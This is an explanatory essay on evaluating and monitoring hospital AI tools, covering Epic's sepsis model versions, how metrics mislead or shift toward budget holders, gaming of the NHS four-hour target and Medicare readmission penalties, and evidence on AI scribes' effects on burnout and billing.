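In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems that had each tuned the second version.

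| Measure (range across the four systems) | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV at the threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version also did well on the stricter test, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (often used when doctors suspect sepsis). So the criticism of the first version doesn't apply equally to the second. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second.

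Even the improved results depend on which patients the researchers counted. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time, about 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A model that detects 60% of the remaining cases detects only about 42% of all cases. Excluding these patients is fair when judging the model's accuracy, but a hospital that wants to know how many septic patients the alert helps should include them.

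The definition of sepsis also matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, and scored the same predictions against three definitions. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes PPV across all levels of sensitivity.

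| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model's AUROC is highest under Medicare's definition of sepsis, but someone more concerned about false alarms would prefer its results under Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals used to train it. Part of that advantage arises because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as septic.

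The mix of patients has a similar effect. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and most people who go home don't have sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, where those with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

In Tuttle and colleagues' study, counting each stay once made the false-alarm rate look better and also raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.86. For patients who developed sepsis, this method used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so earlier false alarms didn't count. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays left little time for a false alarm because they lasted a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

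The hospital should choose the time window that fits how staff will use the score. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but 4 to 8 to find one who developed it later in the stay. The 12-hour figure matters to a nurse who has to go to the bedside now, while the figure for later in the stay is more useful for a watchlist that a team reviews once a day.

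### When success looks like failure

An alert that helps staff prevent deterioration can make the model that produced it look less accurate. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent 20 of those deteriorations. Only 20 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the measured positive predictive value (PPV) is 20% instead of 40%.

A model can also look better when its use harms patients. Suppose a model sorts 200 severely ill patients into a high-risk group and a low-risk group of 100 each. With full treatment, 60 of the high-risk group and 20 of the low-risk group would die. Doctors see the predictions, decide that treatment is futile for the high-risk group and withhold it. As a result, 80 of that group die instead of 60, and the model looks better because more of the deaths it predicted have occurred.

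The table compares these two invented cases. For the alert, it adds 900 patients whom the model didn't flag, 20 of whom deteriorate.

| | Helpful alert: before | Helpful alert: after | Harmful prediction: before | Harmful prediction: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes | 60 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

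A hospital that monitored only accuracy would investigate the alert that prevented 20 deteriorations and keep the model that led to 20 extra deaths.

Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) call models of the second kind harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. They showed mathematically that a model can harm patients while still ranking them well by risk after deployment. They also showed that good calibration both before and after deployment is less reassuring than it seems, because it means that using the model hasn't changed how often patients with a given predicted risk deteriorate. For example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% deteriorated before staff saw the predictions, and 30% still do.

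Alerts can also change which patients count as having the condition. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would otherwise have received neither. That patient could then meet the definition, which would make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably limited, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and recorded sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new one arrived.

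PPV may fall after launch because the patients have changed or because the treatment is working. Which one it is matters for the "action" column of a monitoring plan. If staff automatically retrain the model when PPV falls, it will learn from records in which many flagged patients did well because a nurse came. The new model may then give similar patients lower scores, and they may not get a nurse's visit.

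A hospital can tell the explanations apart only if it knows what would have happened without the alert. It can record scores silently before launch, but this baseline becomes less useful as patients and practice change. It can introduce the alert on some wards before others, preferably in random order. It can also compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did at Stanford. Turning off an established alert to test it is harder. Wong, Currey and colleagues couldn't test both sepsis models silently because the hospitals relied on them for care.

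### Cheap and costly metrics

The easiest metrics to collect are those that software already logs, such as uptime, errors, response times and the number of users. For example, Stanford can report that clinicians used ChatEHR's chat function for 23,000 sessions in about three months, at an average of $0.16 per query. Revenue is also fairly easy to track because the finance department already counts it, but it is harder to determine how much of it an AI system produced. Measuring time savings properly takes more work than estimating them from an assumption.

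Widespread use of an AI system doesn't prove its quality. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rated its responses, and two-thirds of their ratings were positive. When Shah and colleagues checked a sample of its summaries against patients' records, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims in each, including details missing from the record and statements that contradicted it. To keep costs down, they had another language model do the comparison, and that model probably makes mistakes too.

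Monitoring patient outcomes costs more because staff have to link each prediction to what later happened to the patient. IHI says most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding to do this comprehensively. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that AI might improve care but asked, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?"

Detecting changes in rare outcomes also requires large numbers of patients. Suppose a hospital compares two periods and wants an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall in PPV from 24% to 20%, it needs about 1,700 alerts from each period. To detect a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.8% of admissions, it needs about 73,000 admissions from each period. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need more than seven years to collect that data, and would probably have replaced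 the software by then. Several hospitals could pool their results, but they would first have to agree on what to measure.

Hospitals have good reasons to consider cost when they choose metrics. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how a panel at the University of California, San Francisco, kept measures that it rated both highly important and at least moderately feasible. But a hospital may drop an outcome because it is hard to measure, and people may later assume that it wasn't important.

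Burdens on patients and families are especially easy to miss. A hospital's records may show that a patient moved to another unit, but not that relatives had to travel further to visit. Hospitals usually learn about some harms from patients and families, but Joyce and colleagues point out that AI tools are largely invisible to both groups. A family may report a missed diagnosis without knowing that software played a part. Few complaints about a tool could therefore mean that it causes little harm or that nobody has connected the harm to it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars, where crash counts mean little unless we also know how far the cars drove and which crashes the companies recorded.

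Interviewing a small sample of people would take much less time than tracking everyone. Interviewing 100 families for 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours a year, compared with the 6,570 hours that Stanford's hospice tool is supposed to save. The interviews could show whether families had welcomed the conversation about hospice, but not whether the tool changed how long patients lived.

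## Why metrics might shift toward the most powerful stakeholder

Cost explains some of the gaps in what hospitals measure. A less charitable explanation is that hospitals end up tracking whatever matters to the people who can shut a system down. No study seems to have followed a hospital AI system's metrics for several years to see whether this happens. The evidence comes instead from interviews, research on other organizations, and two hospital targets unrelated to AI.

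### A claim that can be tested

Over time, the metrics used to decide whether to keep an AI system may come to reflect the interests of the most powerful stakeholder, meaning whoever controls the system's budget, data or contract. Administrators usually control the budget. A vendor may control data that the hospital would need to check the product. The contract may be the hospital's agreement with the vendor or with a payer.

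*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines power more broadly, as the capacity to bring about intended outcomes, whether through force, incentives, expertise or argument. This definition is probably more realistic, but it would make it circular to claim that metrics shift toward the most powerful stakeholder, because anyone who got the metric they wanted would count as powerful. By contrast, a researcher can find out who approves the budget before knowing what happened to the metrics.

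To test whether metrics shift toward the most powerful stakeholder, a researcher would list the metrics the hospital used at launch and at each later review, and how much each one counted. The researcher would also write down in advance which metrics each stakeholder would prefer. The claim would be wrong if the metrics stayed the same, if they shifted toward what patients and nurses prefer as often as toward what the budget holder prefers, or if they shifted in the same direction no matter who held the money.

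Some results would be hard to interpret. If the budget holder chose the metrics at the start, there may be no shift to observe. If administrators control the budget and a vendor controls the data, the claim doesn't predict which of them will prevail. The definition of power also leaves out clinicians' ability to ignore a tool. If metrics followed the wishes of staff who could refuse to use the tool, the definition would be too narrow.

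Shifting metrics toward a powerful stakeholder doesn't always harm everyone else. For example, a payer may want fewer readmissions, and so do most patients.

### Bills, budgets, vendors and sponsors

Hospitals have to record diagnoses and procedures to get paid, so metrics built on billing data add almost no cost. Payers decide what a bill must contain, so they influence the data before anyone chooses a metric, even if nobody intends it. The care management algorithm's use of cost may be an example.

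Budget renewal adds pressure to show a financial return. A finance director can compare two tools more easily if both have a dollar figure. Stanford had one for its transfer tool but not for its hospice tool. If a hospital cut every tool without a dollar figure in a lean year, most of the remaining tools would be ones it judges by money, even though nobody had changed a metric. AI scribes, which can affect both billing and doctors' working hours, could face the same pressure. Hospitals can resist it, since Stanford was running its hospice tool without a dollar figure.

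Vendors can influence metrics by supplying a dashboard with the software. A hospital without its own data scientists may use whatever measures the dashboard includes. Changing vendors later can be expensive, and Hopkins and colleagues describe how applications built around one company's model can be costly to move to another. A vendor's motives can also be hard to judge. Epic's advice to ignore some early sepsis scores had a technical justification, but it also removed many sepsis cases from the evaluation.

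The people who review a tool may also be the ones who asked for it. Department leaders are often accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a leader who championed a tool can find a success to report without being dishonest. If a useless tool is measured on ten unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of improving noticeably by luck, the chance that at least one improves is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A leader who reports that metric this year and a different lucky one next year will gradually fill the dashboard with favorable results.

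### What nobody checks

A hospital can also avoid awkward news by not looking for it. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Kellie Owens, Zachary Griffen and Lasya Damaraju interviewed 21 experts, all but two of them in the United States. Ten were clinical informaticians, five worked on AI law or ethics, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians. Nearly all of them discussed data drift or problems caused by poor data and modelling decisions. Yet the interviewers found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres. (Stanford's framework suggests that such plans do exist, though perhaps not many.)

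One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything." The team's first rule was to check each model at least once a year. A computer scientist had worked in an IT department where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum," in which many professions work on a system but none takes charge of maintaining it. A machine-learning researcher doubted that monitoring was a researcher's job, and others thought IT departments were too busy. A legal expert said relying on physicians to catch errors was like sending every soccer player except the goalkeeper off the field.

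Owens and colleagues also see "strategic ignorance" in hospitals' behaviour. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses this term for ignorance that people maintain because it protects them. For example, a hospital that never monitored a model may be harder to hold liable for the harm it caused. The interviews support part of this argument. One informatician said that people know very well about the bias in their models but don't want to be left behind, which suggests that they knew the risks and hurried anyway. But this doesn't show that anyone declined to monitor a model to escape liability. Owens and colleagues take that idea mainly from earlier research.

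Some harms are easy to miss even when nobody is trying to ignore them. One participant imagined several nurses who each notice, months apart, that a tool has worked badly for a middle-aged Muslim woman. Each nurse sees few such patients and assumes the failure is a one-off, so nobody who could act on the pattern learns of it.

All the participants did some academic research, and the interviewers found many of them through personal contacts and referrals, so smaller hospitals may differ. A hospital that turned down a free and easy check would be better evidence of strategic ignorance than one that didn't build an expensive check, since the latter may just be short of staff.

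### Who gets asked

If patients and nurses helped to choose a system's objectives, they might offset the influence of whoever pays for it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI in various industries and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58% had involved typical users in developing a system. But 32% said that their system affected people who didn't use it, and only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, and 4% had involved members of the public. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether developers consulted that group. Hospital patients are often affected by systems they don't use themselves, such as those that send alerts to nurses.

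When asked who decides which stakeholders to involve, respondents most often named the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal team (35%). Nearly all ten interviewees said that their own management or a customer's management had set the system's objective. None described choosing it with users or other affected people. Outsiders mostly took part later, by testing prototypes (42%) or usability (41%), when they could still improve a screen but could not change the system's purpose. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want."

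These percentages may not carry over to hospitals, which have ethics committees and professional rules that many other businesses lack. Three-quarters of the survey's respondents came from an online research panel. Still, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, write that clinicians are rarely consulted when hospitals buy AI. They warn that a tool may improve a metric administrators value while making work worse for frontline staff. They don't give figures for how often this happens.

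Consulting more stakeholders doesn't guarantee them influence. A computer scientist in the responsibility vacuum study recommended forming a team from several stakeholder groups so that, if the choice proved wrong, "you can all share the blame together."

### Goals as a bargain

In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March argued that only people have goals, and that what looks like an organization's goal is a bargain within a coalition whose members still disagree. They rejected the common view that an organization, such as a hospital, has goals of its own that its managers carry out.

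Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, explains how such a bargain can set policy. Members want something in return for their support, often a commitment about what the organization will do. His example is a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields over others.

A hospital's finance director might agree to fund an alert if staff report the ICU days it saves, while the head of nursing might agree to use it if staff also report the number of pages per shift. The choice of metrics would then be a deal between the two, and if money became tight, the finance director could ask to change it in finance's favor.

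Cyert and March also expected people to slant the information they pass on, and recipients to allow for the slant. A budget holder who expects a sponsor to exaggerate the benefits to patients may therefore insist on dollar figures. But dollar figures can be uncertain too, like Stanford's estimate of what its chat function saves.

Cyert and March thought that organizations often handle conflicting goals by attending to them at different times, so this theory doesn't imply that the strongest member always wins. A hospital might emphasize savings during a budget crisis and safety after a scandal, and its metrics would shift back and forth. A researcher who looked only at the two years after a budget cut could mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

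Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed in 1997 that managers pay most attention to stakeholders who have power, legitimacy and urgency. Legitimacy means others see a claim as proper, and urgency means it is important and can't wait. A patient with undetected sepsis has an urgent and legitimate claim but little power, and so depends on someone else to press it. A payer negotiating next year's contract may have all three. But the theory is about managers' attention, and a manager can listen carefully to a patient's family without changing a metric.

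Some of the evidence that power affects how organizations apply their own criteria comes from universities. In a 1974 study, Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik measured the power of a university's departments by interviewing department heads and counting each department's seats on major committees. The more powerful a department was, the less its budget and teaching staff depended on its workload and student demand. The two measures of power agreed, which suggests that a researcher could measure power in a hospital from committee records.

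*Rational and Coalition Models of Job Evaluation* found in six years of data from one university that a department's power could affect job evaluation, which is supposed to depend on the jobs themselves. Hills and Mahoney (1978) reported in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* that bargaining between coalitions was easiest to see when resources were scarce. If hospitals behave similarly, their AI metrics should shift most in years when resources are scarce.

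The closest evidence on changing metrics comes from a bank. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer followed a bonus plan based on a "balanced scorecard," which is meant to stop managers from judging performance by money alone. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some measures on the scorecard, used others that weren't on it and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave more weight to financial measures than to nonfinancial ones. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

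The supervisors did not give more weight to the nonfinancial measures that best predicted financial results, which suggests they weren't learning from experience. But they also tended to prefer measures with explicit targets, so convenience may explain part of the pattern.

### How a reward changes the work

Rewarding people for a budget holder's preferred metric can change how they spend their time. *Multitask principal–agent analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. Rewarding a measured task makes people work harder at it but draws effort away from the others. For this reason, critics of paying teachers by test scores predict that teachers will neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

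A small invented example shows the effect. A hospital team divides its spare time between answering pages quickly, which software times, and reviewing patients whom the alert missed, which nobody records. Let x be the weekly hours spent on pages, y the hours spent on missed patients, and b a bonus for each hour spent on pages. The team chooses x and y to make this as large as possible:

(6 + b)x + 6y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

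The 6s stand for the satisfaction the team gets from an hour of either task. The subtracted terms stand for effort, and the last of them makes each task more tiring when the team spends longer on the other. The best choice satisfies x + ½y = 6 + b and y + ½x = 6, which gives these hours:

| | Answering pages | Reviewing missed patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (b = 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Bonus (b = 3) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

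The bonus doubles the time spent answering pages, which is the recorded task, and halves the time spent reviewing missed patients. If an hour of either task helps patients equally, patients benefit overall. But if an hour of review helps them more than twice as much as an hour of answering pages, they are worse off, even though the dashboard will still show an improvement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a job that is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured part. When time spent on one task reduces the time left for the other, the best contract in their model pays a fixed wage with no bonus. The blog Healthcare Economist applies their work to payers, who increasingly reward the quality they can observe but can't observe a doctor's bedside manner or some clinical outcomes.

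People can also improve a metric without doing anything useful. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2018) gives the example of Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to sell more products opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

This theory takes the metric as given, so it can't explain why someone chose it. But it suggests how a metric could become entrenched. When the team doubles its time on pages, response times improve, and the budget holder has a reason to give response times more weight at the next review.

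Managers may also forget that a metric is only a proxy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this "surrogation." In two experiments, they found that managers were more likely to treat a measure as the goal itself when their pay depended on that measure alone than when it depended on several measures of the same goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy.

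One possible reason is that measures are easier to think about than strategy. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people read about measures than when they read about strategy.

Surrogation, in which people come to treat a proxy as the goal itself, could shift metrics without any struggle over power. Suppose a team running an AI alert tracks ICU transfers as a proxy for dangerous illness. Three years later the original members have left, and their successors, using the same dashboard, regard fewer transfers as the purpose of the alert.

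### England's four-hour target

The British government funds England's National Health Service (NHS) and sets its targets. From the end of 2004, it expected emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that the share of patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

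Some of the improvement came from gaming. Bevan and Hood described hospitals that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them in time. Researchers found a spike in the number of patients leaving the department just before the four-hour mark. A public inquiry led by Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that leaders at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust with appalling standards of care, had put access targets and financial balance ahead of patients.

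The target may nevertheless have saved many lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye compared the actual pattern of waits with an estimate of the pattern without the target. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, but Gruber and colleagues attribute the lower mortality mainly to the shorter waits. Their result depends on how well they estimated what would have happened without the target.

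The government had the money and imposed the metric it wanted, which fits the claim that metrics shift toward the most powerful stakeholder. But voters and patients also wanted shorter waits, and patients seem to have benefited despite the gaming.

Later changes to the target are more relevant to metric shift. A new government lowered the standard from 98% to 95% in 2010, citing clinical concerns. The NHS in England last met the 95% standard in July 2015. After performance fell to about 65% in December 2022, NHS leaders set an interim goal of 76% for March 2024. The interim goal made success easier for the people responsible for achieving it. It may also have been sensible, since hospitals have little reason to try to meet a target that nobody can reach.

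### US readmission penalties

Medicare began penalizing hospitals for excess readmissions in October 2012, starting with patients treated for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues found that readmission rates for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while rates for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%.

Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a change in electronic billing standards explained nearly half of the apparent fall in readmission rates for the targeted conditions. Around the time the programme was announced, the change let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. Patients therefore looked sicker in the claims data, which lowered the risk-adjusted readmission rate even if just as many of them came back.

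The more serious dispute is over whether the programme increased deaths. In 2018, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues studied about eight million hospital stays and found that the programme was associated with more deaths within 30 days of discharge among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. One fear is that hospitals had become reluctant to readmit people who needed care. Rohan Khera and colleagues pointed out that deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme, and found no sharp change when it began. The Medicare commission MedPAC also concluded that the programme had not increased mortality. Because there was no randomized comparison, the answer depends heavily on how researchers project earlier trends.

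The size of Medicare's penalties fits the claim that metrics might shift toward the most powerful stakeholder. A hospital can lose up to 3% of its Medicare operating payments for excess readmissions. A separate Medicare programme ties 2% of payments to overall performance. Clinical outcomes, which include deaths, usually make up a quarter of that score, so they affect about 0.5% of payments. Medicare normally has to pay again when a patient is readmitted, but not when a patient dies at home.

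A later revision to Medicare's penalties fits this pattern less well. Since October 2018, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of low-income patients, as Congress required. The change reduced penalties for many hospitals that serve poor communities, even though Medicare controlled the money and the data. Hospitals had argued that the original comparison was unfair, and they had allies in Congress.

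Both targets came from outside the hospital and applied to whole institutions. An insurer that sets a target for how long patients stay in a nursing home has more direct control over individual cases. Metrics for a single AI system may also be easier to change quietly, because changing them requires no law or public announcement.

### Telling power apart from its rivals

A metric can move toward the budget holder's interests for reasons that have little to do with power. The new metric may be easier to collect, a regulator may require it, or staff may have learned that it works better. For each explanation, the table gives an observation that would support it.

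| Explanation | Why the metric changed | Observation that would favour it over power |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | The old metric took too much work | When a patient outcome becomes cheap to collect, the hospital adopts it and lets it affect decisions |
| Regulation | A rule required the new metric | Hospitals under the rule change together, whoever controls their budgets, while exempt hospitals don't change |
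| Honest learning | Staff found a better measure | The evidence came before the change, and staff also drop metrics that make the budget holder's preferred system look good |

A hospital might judge its deterioration alert by deaths at first and by ICU days saved two years later. Ease of measurement is a weak explanation for the change, because deaths are simple to count, while estimating days saved requires a guess about what would have happened without the alert. A more plausible explanation is that staff learned deaths were too rare to show an effect. The minutes of the meeting where the metric was changed would help test this. If staff had calculated that they needed several more years of data on deaths, they had a good reason to look for another metric, although not necessarily ICU days. If the finance office asked for the change just before a budget review and nobody mentioned the data,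 the office's power becomes a more likely explanation.

Hospitals sometimes work hard to collect financial metrics, as Stanford's finance team did, so convenience can't be the whole explanation. But a hospital has to stay solvent, and Stanford's effort doesn't show that financial results outweigh patients' interests when the two conflict.

The effects of regulation are harder to separate from those of power in the United States, because Medicare both regulates and pays hospitals. Exemptions can help separate them. For example, small rural hospitals with "critical access" status don't face Medicare's readmission penalties. If they adopted readmissions as a metric for their AI systems at the same rate as other hospitals, the penalties probably wouldn't be the cause.

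The most informative event would be a change in who controls the money while the software, the rules and the evidence stay the same. Suppose some hospitals moved from fee for service to contracts that reward lower spending, and cost measures rose from 30% to 50% of the metrics that decided whether those hospitals kept their AI systems. If cost measures rose only from 30% to 40% at similar hospitals whose contracts didn't change, the extra ten percentage points would be evidence that the contract mattered. A researcher would still have to check whether patients' interests counted for less, because a hospital with a new contract has a legitimate reason to watch its spending more closely.

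## AI scribes: one tool judged by clinicians, hospitals, payers and patients

AI scribes offer a partial test of whether measures of success shift toward the interests of whoever controls the money. Clinicians wanted less paperwork, but a clinical note also determines how much a hospital or practice can charge, so doctors, hospitals, payers and patients can each judge the same software by a different result. Scribes are also used widely enough to provide some evidence. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, reports that every large health system in another survey had adopted AI for clinical documentation.

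### From conversation to bill

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scribe made by Abridge worked in six US health systems. The clinician selected the visit from the day's schedule, asked for the patient's spoken consent and started recording. The software then turned the recording into a draft note in the standard medical format. The clinician could highlight any passage to see the transcript or hear the audio behind it, before editing the draft and sending it to the patient's record. Staff told patients that the recording and transcript would be erased after a short grace period.

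Next, the clinician, a professional coder or another piece of software translates the note into codes. Diagnosis codes record what is wrong with the patient, and service codes record what the clinician did. An ordinary office visit gets a level, up to 5, based on either how complex the clinician's decisions were or how long the visit took. Suppose a doctor renews a prescription for a patient's stable diabetes and also reviews their high blood pressure. A note that mentions only the diabetes will usually support level 3, while one that mentions both conditions can support level 4 for the same work.

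Medicare gives each service a number of relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the clinician's work, the practice's overheads and the cost of malpractice insurance. Before local adjustments, the fee is:

payment = RVUs × dollars per RVU

In 2025 Medicare paid about $32.35 per RVU. Private insurers negotiate their own rates, so the same note can be worth more under one contract than another.

Some scribes also suggest billing codes. For inpatient stays, hospitals use separate coding tools, which search the chart for secondary diagnoses that could move the stay into a higher-paying group. The two products are starting to overlap, since some inpatient tools also listen to conversations and some scribe companies are expanding into hospital wards. But most research on scribes covers office visits, while insurers' largest dollar estimates are for inpatient coding.

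### What clinicians gain

The best evidence that scribes help clinicians comes from randomized trials. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, describes one in which Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians to DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla on a scale of 0 to 400. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports a wide plausible range for DAX, from 7.9 to 71.9 points. Both scribes also improved physicians' well-being scores.

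*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* summarizes three randomized trials. In one at an academic centre, apparently the trial already described, time spent on notes fell by about 9.5%, and burnout and workload fell somewhat. Physicians also had to correct clinically significant errors in the drafts. A second trial introduced the scribe to different groups in a random order and found less exhaustion and disengagement. In the third, participants switched between conditions, and the trial found less burnout and shorter note times.

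Randomization rules out many other explanations for the benefit, such as a quieter season at the clinic. But physicians know whether they have a scribe, and they report their own burnout, so enthusiasm for the tool may account for part of the improvement. In the systematic review, the range where a new study's result would probably fall included no improvement in burnout. Most of the research covers Abridge and DAX Copilot, so buyers of other products have less evidence to use.

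A widely quoted drop in burnout comes from a weaker study design, in which Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians before they started using Abridge's scribe and again after 30 days. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. One health system left out the burnout question, so these percentages cover 184 clinicians, and the drop amounts to about 24 people. The definition of burnout included clinicians who were only beginning to feel it, and with a stricter cutoff the share fell from 18.4% to 12.2%.

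The study had no control group, and the clinicians had volunteered. Of the 451 volunteers, 40% did not complete both surveys, and those who had stopped using the scribe had little reason to fill in the second one. Abridge sent out the surveys for five of the six health systems, the answers weren't anonymous, and the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge." An Abridge employee co-wrote the paper. In the study's favour, the two researchers who analysed the data received no money from Abridge and had registered their plan in advance. Given the trials, the improvement may well be real, but a hospital should probably not expect a 13-point improvement a year later.

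Some pilots found less burnout, but in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, physicians in one medical group saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes with no significant change in burnout. That average, which covered only the heaviest users, comes to little more than one hour over a working week, yet most of the physicians believed they were saving hours a week outside clinic.

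Other estimates of time saved vary widely. A multisite study found 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled appointments. PHTI reports a saving of about two hours per physician per year, from a study of more than 2.5 million scribe uses. *Beyond human ears* describes what seems to be the same programme, in which more than 7,000 physicians used scribes over 14 months. Together, these last two sets of figures imply a saving of less than half a minute per recorded visit.

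An AI scribe can make clinicians feel much better even when it saves them little time, because writing notes is mentally tiring. In Olson and colleagues' study, the average score for the mental effort of writing notes fell from 7.1 to 4.5 out of 10, while after-hours work fell by less than an hour a week. A hospital that judged its scribe by minutes saved could cancel a tool its doctors wanted to keep.

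### What hospitals earn

*Beyond Time Saved* cites an estimate that burnout costs the United States $4.6 billion a year through physicians who leave or cut their hours. But a hospital can't easily tell which doctors would have resigned without a scribe, whereas it can quickly see from billing records whether revenue has risen.

The strongest financial study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It covers about 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. It compares how billing changed for the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with how it changed over the same weeks for the 867 who did not. Adopters gained 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) a week relative to the others. At Medicare's 2025 rate, that is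 $3,044 a year per physician, with a plausible range of roughly $1,400 to $4,600. The figure doesn't subtract the cost of the software.

The two groups' billing followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it less likely that adopters' billing was already growing faster. But physicians chose whether and when to start using a scribe. If a doctor signed up when already planning to see more patients, the comparison would overstate the software's effect. The data also come from a single health system. According to UCSF, a gift from Ken and Kathy Hao supported the work, so a scribe vendor does not appear to have paid for it.

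Holmgren and colleagues couldn't determine whether the extra RVUs came from more care or from higher coding. At UCSF, visits rose by 2.8% and RVUs by 5.8%, so extra visits could account for roughly half of the increase if each generated the usual number of RVUs. The rest would then come from more RVUs per visit, which might reflect sicker patients, more services, fuller notes or exaggerated codes. UCSF had not required adopters to see more patients.

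Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the notes, but a claim that an insurer pays at a lower level may not count as a denial. The data also end six months before Cigna, a large insurer, began automatically reducing many high-level claims.

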